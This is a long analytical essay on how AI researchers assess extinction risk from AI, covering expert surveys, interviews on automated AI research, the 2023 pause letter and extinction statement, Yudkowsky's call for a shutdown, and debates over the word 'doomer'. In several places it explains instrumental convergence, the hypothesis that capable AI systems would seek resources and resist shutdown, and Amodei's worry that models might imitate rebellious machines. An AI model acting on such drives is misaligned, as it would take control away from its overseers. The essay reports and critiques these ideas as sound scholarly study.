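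One in five is much more than the few per cent who wrote about alignment for UCL, but the difference shouldn't be read as a trend, because a short list of broad categories gives each of them a larger share than 51 narrow labels would. The poll does allow a comparison between concern about catastrophe and concern about misalignment within a single group, which otherwise takes two surveys. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same results, says that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That is about twice as many as named misalignment as the greatest risk, so many of those who take catastrophe seriously must have put some other danger first. Some of them may expect a person to cause the catastrophe.

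Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech put "almost 40%" in its headline, while Alliancy added the first two groups and wrote that more than half of researchers want to slow down.

The sample is too weak to support either headline as a claim about the field. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 39.2% would be

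1.96 × √(0.392 × 0.608 / 103) ≈ 0.094,

or about nine percentage points in each direction. The true share could then be anything from 30% to 49%, and the combined 54.9% could easily be a minority. The gap between structural effects and misalignment could also be chance.

Self-selection is a bigger problem than chance. A margin of error assumes a random sample, but this was a news site's online poll, for which Playtech gives no response rate. It ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, when researchers with strong opinions about extinction had more reason than usual to answer. Playtech warns that the poll does not represent a scientific consensus. The poll is poor evidence of how common it is for researchers to want a slowdown, but good evidence that some do in several parts of the world, since 43.7% of respondents came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from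 North America.

### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* measured how much AI experts know about safety research and whether those who know less also worry less. Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, some professional contacts, and participants in the AI safety fellowship he belonged to. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship.

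Field asked respondents how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Their answers to the statements fell into two clusters. People with the *AI as controllable tool* view tended to agree that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People with the *AI as uncontrollable agent* view expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

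The clusters are patterns in the correlations between answers, so they don't divide respondents neatly into two camps. In the best-known result, 78% of Field's respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the figure is from his abstract; his tables have 77%). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". If everybody answered both questions, at least 20% of the sample agreed with both statements.

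An engineer can think that most talk of doom is exaggerated and still want colleagues to guard against disasters. The 78% agreement is therefore evidence of broad support for taking the subject seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers would accept claims about extinction. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and 42% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

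### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system that runs a port and a system that searches for new proofs would both do their jobs better with more computing power, and neither could do its job after someone switched it off. If both systems are capable enough to plan around these facts, each has a reason to gain resources and resist being shut down, even though nobody gave it either aim. This is why the paper clip machine is dangerous even if it doesn't hate people, since they might interfere with its goal.

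Much of the argument for extinction depends on instrumental convergence, so it matters whether AI researchers know the idea. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of it, but in the body of the paper he gives that figure for those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the idea.

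Even the 63% is less damning than it looks, because machine learning is a big field and researchers in one area often don't know the vocabulary of another. Field found that 43% of the same experts were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how models learn from examples, and 41% with Markov random fields, a standard statistical tool.

About 51% of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At most 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence", so at least 14% of respondents must have agreed with the statement without knowing the term.

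### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

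These comparisons involve few people. About 23 of the 111 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so the difference between 29% and 41% amounts to two or three people. Field concludes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern, but the correlation he reports between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated is weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

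A correlation of that size could come almost entirely from the safety researchers. They know the terms because they work on the subject, and they chose the work at least partly because they were worried. Their averages in Field's table are all exact sevenths, so they seem to come from seven people, about 8% of those who stated their occupation. These seven rated the claim that risks are overstated 1.7 points lower than everyone else on a five-point scale. Suppose they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher, and that the standard deviation of that rating was 1.3. (For the claim about overstated risks, it was 1.19.) Even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

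−(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.16,

which is more than two-thirds of the one Field found. The two assumptions are guesses, but not extravagant ones.

The causation could also run the other way, since a researcher who finds rogue superintelligence implausible has little reason to read about it. Most astronomers haven't read much astrology, but that isn't why they are sceptical of it. Safety advocates can reply that astronomers at least know what astrology claims, whereas some of Field's respondents do seem to have misjudged what the warnings are about. One respondent said critics wrongly assume that "those warning of catastrophic AI risk are talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

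Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning concepts. Sceptics can therefore argue that some people may be frightened because they don't understand machine learning, just as safety advocates can argue that others are calm because they don't know the safety research. Few safety advocates would accept the sceptics' inference from a small correlation, so they shouldn't rely on the same kind of inference themselves.

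A randomized experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included one. He assigned each participant one of four short readings, one of them unrelated to extinction, and measured their opinions before and after. Concern rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected a large effect but might well have missed a modest one. Each reading also took less than five minutes, so it was a poor substitute for knowing a body of research.

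Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low concern, but nobody has shown that it explains much. Much of the disagreement is about substance. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce artificial general intelligence, and safety researchers were much more likely to think so than academics. Teaching the sceptics about instrumental convergence would not settle that question, because the idea is about what a very capable system would do, not whether anyone can build one.

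### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can show the reasoning behind survey answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

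Twenty of the 25 interviewees, including at least four of the nine academics, identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that such automation would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could understand or control it. Six interviewees raised the concentration of power, and six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. An interviewee could hold any of these fears without expecting extinction.

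Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that it would cause explosive growth. Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't predict which ideas will.

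Part of the gap probably comes from experience. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched the systems improve every year while one objection after another proved false. Incentives may matter as much. Interviewees at the companies conceded that strong believers tend to leave academia to join them, and more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

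The contrast with academics seems to apply to the leading AI companies but not to industry in general. A typical machine learning engineer at a bank or a retailer works no closer to recursive self-improvement than a professor does. Karanam reports that the same small share of people in industry and academia named existential risk as their main worry. In the UCL survey, people at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and to name hype as their main concern. In Field's survey of 111 people, industry staff rated catastrophic risks as slightly more overstated than academics did.

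The figure of 20 out of 25 is not a reliable estimate for the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues found some interviewees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts or the recommendations of earlier interviewees. Of the 182 people they invited, 157 did not take part. Field alone identified the themes, Claude, Anthropic's language model, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts, and no human double-checked the analysis.

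Despite fears about automated research, interviewees were also split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Some thought a precise threshold would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Almost all interviewees favoured transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research.

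### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Several interviewees also talked about their colleagues. One academic said that a researcher who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A company researcher had the impression that academics couldn't talk about it for fear of losing funding. Interviewees said that managers at the companies encouraged such conversations.

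If they are right, academics may be more worried than it appears. Social scientists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for when most members of a group privately hold a view but keep quiet because each thinks the others reject it. MIRI's case for speaking bluntly depends partly on something like this. When one person says openly what many privately fear, the others learn that they are not alone. But if most academics really are unconvinced, a blunt statement reveals no hidden agreement, and the speaker looks like a crackpot.

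*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2022) asked 480 language-processing researchers what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. About two-thirds of them had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its results are dated. Even then, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

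The researchers were bad at guessing one another's opinions. Only 17% agreed that making existing methods bigger would solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average they guessed that 47% would agree, perhaps because the view's supporters were prominent and talked about it a lot. This suggests that a field can overestimate support for a dramatic view as well as underestimate it. If the same thing happened with extinction, researchers would think their colleagues more frightened than they are, which is the opposite of what MIRI needs.

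Impressions from inside the field therefore deserve some suspicion, whether they suggest more concern or less. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that when he brought up an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people didn't think it was possible. Yet researchers with a first degree from Asia gave the higher extinction estimates in the AI Impacts survey. The groups and the questions differ, but a reader who had heard only the professor would have guessed the reverse. Coxon's account of what AI company staff privately believe is also an impression, although he had worked among them.

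## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement

Signatures on a public letter are firmer evidence of what researchers believe than their colleagues' impressions. AI researchers could sign two such letters in the spring of 2023, and Yudkowsky published a magazine article more extreme than either. All three texts appeared within ten weeks, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The technology hardly changed in that time, but the wording and the supporters differed a lot from one text to the next.

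### The pause letter and the researchers it cited

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories didn't do so quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, did not ask for a halt to all AI research. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay in use.

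The pause letter's central claim was that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The word "extinction" does not appear. The closest passage is a question about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. This is at most a hedged warning of extinction, and someone worried mainly about propaganda could comfortably sign the letter.

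The best-known technical signatories were Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping, and that the institute then began to verify new ones.

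The letter cites twelve works to support its claim about profound risks, and some of the people who wrote them were angry to be cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported objections from four of them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. With their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major, they replied through DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023).

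They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They thought talk of powerful digital minds makes companies look less responsible for what their products do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They also claimed, too strongly, that the letter addresses none of the harms AI already causes. The institute did warn about a flood of propaganda, and it objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line they quote and agree with. But they are right that the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data.

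Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who takes existential risk seriously, objected for a different reason. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that today's AI can make other existential risks worse, even if no one builds a superhuman machine that pursues the wrong goals. It might, for example, distort decisions about climate change or nuclear war. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a work meant claiming its authors' support only for the sentence that cited it. But that sentence concerns systems with human-competitive intelligence, and Dori-Hacohen's point was that AI can do such damage well before it reaches that level. She could fairly complain that the institute had used her paper to support a view of the danger that she had argued against.

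Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and the letter includes no measure. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

### Why early signatories signed

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) set out to learn what the less famous signatories believed. They emailed 143 people, nearly all early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

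Very few of the signatories expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter. Vardi still valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders called AI too important to leave to the free market. Others hoped to prompt regulators to act or to give companies an excuse to be cautious.

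Struckman and Kupiec write that a large majority of signatories did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, though they do not count how many signed for other reasons. MIT News quotes Wired's report on the study, which found that "relatively few" feared a looming threat to humanity. Interviewees talked much more about misinformation, fraud, weapons, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, was an exception. He argued that nobody should build a system more powerful than GPT-4 if there is even a 1% chance that powerful AI wipes out humanity.

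The study is an unreviewed course paper, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. The sample overrepresents MIT because Struckman and Kupiec emailed nearly every early signatory there. The study can't show what share of all signatories feared extinction, but it is good evidence that many people signed without fearing it.

The dispute between the pause letter's signatories and Bender and her *Stochastic Parrots* colleagues looks a bit odd, because the signatories also worried about misinformation and concentrated power, which are both on DAIR's list of real harms. Bender and her colleagues wrote that they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed. Many of those professionals shared their worries, and disagreed mainly about whether a letter that dwelt on powerful digital minds was a good way to raise them.

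### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. On 29 March 2023, Time published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". He argued that getting from the first idea of AI to today's systems had taken more than sixty years, and that learning to make superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. A six-month pause would cover one-sixtieth of those thirty years. He also argued that people could not learn by trial and error, because the first serious error would kill everyone.

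Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said governments should shut down the large computing clusters, track the sale of the chips they use, and limit the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering that limit over time. He wrote that they should also be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

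Researchers couldn't sign a magazine article, so there is no list of technical supporters to compare with the letter's. The article came up at a White House press briefing. Among people who already worried about AI, some were relieved that somebody had spoken so frankly. Others expected it to drive away allies who cared about safety but also wanted to use AI to improve the world.

The airstrike sentence was particularly contentious. Accepting a good deal of extra risk of war to prevent extinction makes much more sense to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely than to someone who thinks it is 5% likely. A ban on building more powerful systems can be justified without such a high probability, as Koppel's 1% argument shows. A researcher could therefore support much of what Yudkowsky demanded without accepting his claim that everyone will die.

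### Who signed the single sentence

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its sentence ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". Hendrycks hoped to make this easier. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, speaks of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Hendrycks calls the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He thought that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

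The signatories of the extinction statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT, and professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leader of Meta did. Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, most notably Sam Altman. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

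| Text | What it claims | What it demands | Some technical signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | "Profound risks"; no mention of extinction | A pause of at least six months above GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Barto, Vardi |
| Yudkowsky in Time, 29 March | Everyone will die if development goes ahead | An indefinite worldwide shutdown | None (an article by one person) |
| Single sentence, 30 May | Extinction is a risk; no probability | That the world treat it as a priority | Bengio, Russell, Barto, Hinton, Hassabis, Sutskever |

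The extinction statement leaves out details that might have made some researchers refuse to sign. It gives no probability or date, so people who expected superintelligence in five years could sign alongside people who expected it in fifty. It names no mechanism, so a person afraid that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could agree with a person afraid of a machine that seeks power. It proposes no policy, so the heads of AI companies could sign the same text as Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to shut down the computers those companies depended on.

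A simple calculation shows how quickly extra content can shrink a list. Suppose a letter makes five separate points, that 80% of researchers accept each one, and that accepting one point makes nobody likelier to accept another. The share who accept all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. If researchers only signed texts they entirely agreed with, a letter with one of these points would have more than twice as many potential signatories as a letter with all five.

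The interviews suggest that people will sign a letter without agreeing with all of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up". Vardi's signature is hard to explain otherwise. A long letter may therefore lose more people over a single point they can't accept than over mild disagreements. For the head of an AI company, a request to stop training its next model is an obvious candidate.

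The letter and the statement differed in more than wording. Hinton left Google in early May, between the two, so that he could speak about the dangers of AI. That freedom may explain his signature on the statement just as well as the wording does. Musk's prominence on the letter may also have put people off signing it, especially at companies he competed with. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, signed both, so the change in wording made no difference to them.

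A strong demand can also attract many signatures when it is aimed at the public. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 134,015 signatures, far too many to have come mostly from AI researchers.

### How much a signature reveals

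The breadth of the sentence put some researchers off. Sara Hooker, then head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, said one reason she hadn't signed it was that she could recite the whole statement during a panel, according to The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher and teacher, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the signatories but still didn't "get it". The statement doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone.

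These are fair complaints about the sentence as an argument, but it is still useful as evidence of opinion. A person who thinks the danger is practically zero, as LeCun does, has good reason not to sign. Someone who signs sincerely must think the danger is large enough to deserve serious effort. Hinton agreed to that much by signing, but his signature is not enough to count him as a supporter of Yudkowsky's claim.

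A signature on the one-sentence statement is better evidence of the signer's views than a signature on the pause letter, because the statement is only about extinction. The pause letter contained a dozen or so claims and proposals, and Vardi could sign it because of one while rejecting most of the others. In April, Barto talked to Struckman and Kupiec about misinformation, careless engineering and systems that optimise for the wrong thing, so he could have signed the pause letter over any of these. A month later he also signed the extinction statement.

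The signatories' sincerity is harder to judge. The Popular Science article raised the possibility that the statement was more hype from big technology companies. A chief executive risks little by signing a statement that commits the company to nothing, and warning of extinction might even advertise how powerful the product is. That suspicion is reasonable for Altman, but it applies poorly to Hinton, who had just resigned from Google, and not at all to academics with nothing to sell.

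The greater weakness is that a list of names doesn't show how many people declined to sign. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted hundreds of AI scientists and public figures as signatories, but the field has tens of thousands of active researchers. Hooker told VentureBeat that extinction had been a "fringe topic" at the International Conference on Learning Representations in early May, and that the few researchers who raised it said they felt marginalised. She complained that, in public, people treated it as the dominant view.

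Hooker was describing what people discussed, which may differ from what they would say in a survey. The AI Impacts survey later in 2023 found a median extinction estimate of 5%, and a researcher can hold that opinion for years without mentioning it at a conference. Her observation also gives some support to the statement she declined to sign. If people who raised the subject felt marginalised, such concerns were difficult to voice, as the preamble claimed.

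Some opponents were also well known. VentureBeat reported that when Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, criticised the talk of doom, LeCun called his comments a "sensible attitude". Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, "pretty much" agreed with Cho, although Hassabis, who runs the company, had signed the extinction statement. In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published its own letter. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories rejected the doomsday predictions, and BCS had called the earlier request for a pause unrealistic.

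The subject may have become easier to raise since then. The journalist Landymore reports in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* that visions of doom were on the minds of many scientists at the NeurIPS conference in San Diego in December 2025. Both this report and Hooker's remark are individual impressions rather than measurements.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

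Many of these critics thought that talk of extinction was harmful as well as wrong. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called spending all our time on it "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space", Fortune (2023) reported. He was more worried about floods of convincing fake accounts on social media. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that people need today. In a June 2023 editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute, the editors of the journal Nature similarly argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulating companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

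Blake Richards, an AI researcher, and three colleagues argued in the magazine Noema that people have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it, so when everyone talks about extinction, other problems get less attention. This is plausible, but the extra attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and fear of one danger from a technology might lead people to notice its other dangers. The philosopher Huw Price, replying to Nature in *Big bang, low bar*, saw no reason why people couldn't attend to both extinction and other problems.

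*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a weak point in each step of the argument. Hype and investment grew along with talk of extinction, but ChatGPT could have caused all three. Even if extinction talk increased investment, it wouldn't follow that people paid less attention to present harms.

Whether a distraction would be bad also depends on how likely extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% may support moving some money from work on bias to work on safety, which a researcher who puts it at zero will consider a complete waste. Even with proof that attention had shifted, they would still disagree about whether the shift was bad.

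Still, present harms did not at first lose attention or money after the letters. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That same month Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, complained that emphasising hypothetical harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

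Funding for work on AI's present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it added $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to DAIR rose from roughly $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023.

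The figures from 2023 make it hard to believe that the extinction statement caused an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms, but they don't show what would have happened without the letters. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, and work on present harms might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the figures could miss a slower change.

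Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes, including how capable AI was of causing them and how large their impact would be.

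The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

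One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146. The 95% confidence interval is then

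0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146,

or from about −0.18 to +0.40. A fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely, but a fall of a tenth of a point would fit the data.

The experiments can't settle what happens in institutions. Participants could worry about everything at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a crowded calendar has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

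The participants were also members of the public, and researchers might respond differently. The closest evidence on researchers is the UCL survey, in which few named existential risk as their greatest worry a year after the one-sentence statement. There is no matching survey from before 2023, so it is unknown whether the letters changed those answers.

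## The word "doomer" and how it works in the argument

In arguments about AI, a *doomer* is someone who thinks that AI-caused extinction is likely, or at least a risk worth acting on. The word is usually dismissive, though some people who share the fear use it too. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, hoping to make fears of extinction easier to voice, and by mid-June news sites were reporting attacks on "doomers".

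### From peak oil to artificial intelligence

In 2008 a Canadian newspaper described internet forums where people who called themselves doomers expected the oil supply to fail and society to collapse soon afterwards. One encouraged his readers to modify their homes for the apocalypse and consider not having children. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan turned the Doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". By 2020 the BBC was writing about "climate doomers", whose favourite paper claimed that nobody could prevent a breakdown of civilisation. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that the paper's "doomist framing" led to the same inaction as denying climate change.

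A doomer in this older sense has often given up, so the word fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly. They campaign for an international halt because they think it could still save everyone. Amodei keeps some of the older meaning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He defines "doomerism" partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. The book's title isn't doomerism by that definition, since it predicts extinction only if someone builds superintelligence. But Amodei also uses the word for thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", a criticism of how people think and talk, whatever they conclude.

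Headlines from June 2023 show that technology journalists expected their readers to know the word. On 6 June, SiliconANGLE (2023) used "doomers" in an article about an essay by Marc Andreessen. The next day, the word was in the full headline of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). A week later, it was in the headline of Kahn's (2023) report from a Meta event in Paris, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. The word's spread in 2023 is hard to measure, because there seems to be no count of how often people used it before and after the open letters.

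Some of these uses may also be the journalists' own. Andreessen called sincere believers in the danger "Baptists", after the preachers who wanted alcohol banned, as opposed to the "Bootleggers" who made money from the ban. LeCun did use the word "doomer" himself. Muffett's *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reproduces a LeCun post titled "The Doomer's Delusion".

### Three views under one name

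People call someone a "doomer" for thinking extinction is plausible enough to act on, for thinking it probable, or for wanting to halt the development of more powerful AI. Amodei holds only the first of these views. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability", but denies that it is "inevitable, or even probable".

Amodei rejects the stronger claim because of how he thinks AI systems learn. Pessimists usually argue from instrumental convergence: since power helps with almost any goal, a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek it and eventually take it from people. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument for proof. Their argument depends on a system single-mindedly pursuing a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He still worries, because this makes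 models unpredictable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that exterminating people is justified because people eat animals.

Amodei also had reasons to oppose a halt. He wanted limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent danger, partly because government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who may be right to doubt the risk. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports a more personal reason. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, and Amodei expects AI to speed up such progress. According to a CNN summary on CEO Interviews, he called on the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace", which is well short of a halt.

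A person can support a halt without thinking extinction is likely, as James Koppel's 1% argument against building anything more powerful than GPT-4 illustrates. Soares holds all three views.

The press sometimes stretches the word further. Fortune (2026) describes the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be "a net negative for humanity". Someone who expects AI to ruin the job market and kill nobody would qualify. The number of doomers among AI researchers therefore depends heavily on the definition:

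| Meaning of "doomer" | Closest survey result | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction plausible enough to act on | At least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes (AI Impacts, 2023) | 57.8% |
| Thinks extinction probable | More than a 50% chance of extremely bad outcomes (AI Impacts, 2023) | At most about 14% |
| Wants a halt | Prefers much slower progress (AI Impacts, 2024) | 9% |
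| Thinks AI a net negative | Thinks the risks exceed the benefits (UCL, 2024) | 9% |

None of these results exactly matches the definition of "doomer". Much slower progress is not a halt, and 5% is an arbitrary threshold for "worth acting on". Still, the word could refer to more than half of the field or to less than a tenth. LeCun wrote in his post that the scientists who agree with doomers are "an infinitesimal minority in the AI community". That may be roughly fair for people who think extinction is likely and also want the strict controls he lists, but it is badly wrong for people who think extinction is plausible.

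### Who answers the argument

LeCun's post has eleven numbered steps, starting from "AI is likely to kill us all". From this he derives a series of demands, including that a few companies must monopolise AI and that governments must ban open source, the free release of a system for anyone to use and modify. The later steps are about frightening the public and raising money from "clueless billionaires". LeCun doesn't explain in any of the steps why AI is unlikely to kill us all. He also attributes to doomers policies that some of them oppose. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted to stop the big AI companies as well, with no exceptions, rather than give them a monopoly.

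LeCun answered the argument in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview in which "doomers" is the interviewer's word. He said that nobody would switch on an untested superintelligence and hope for the best. Engineers would refine it over a long time until it was safe, as they did with jet engines. He said they could also hard-wire objectives that constrain everything the system does, which he compared to writing laws for people. He denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, citing orangutans, which are clever but are not a social species and have no wish to rule anyone.

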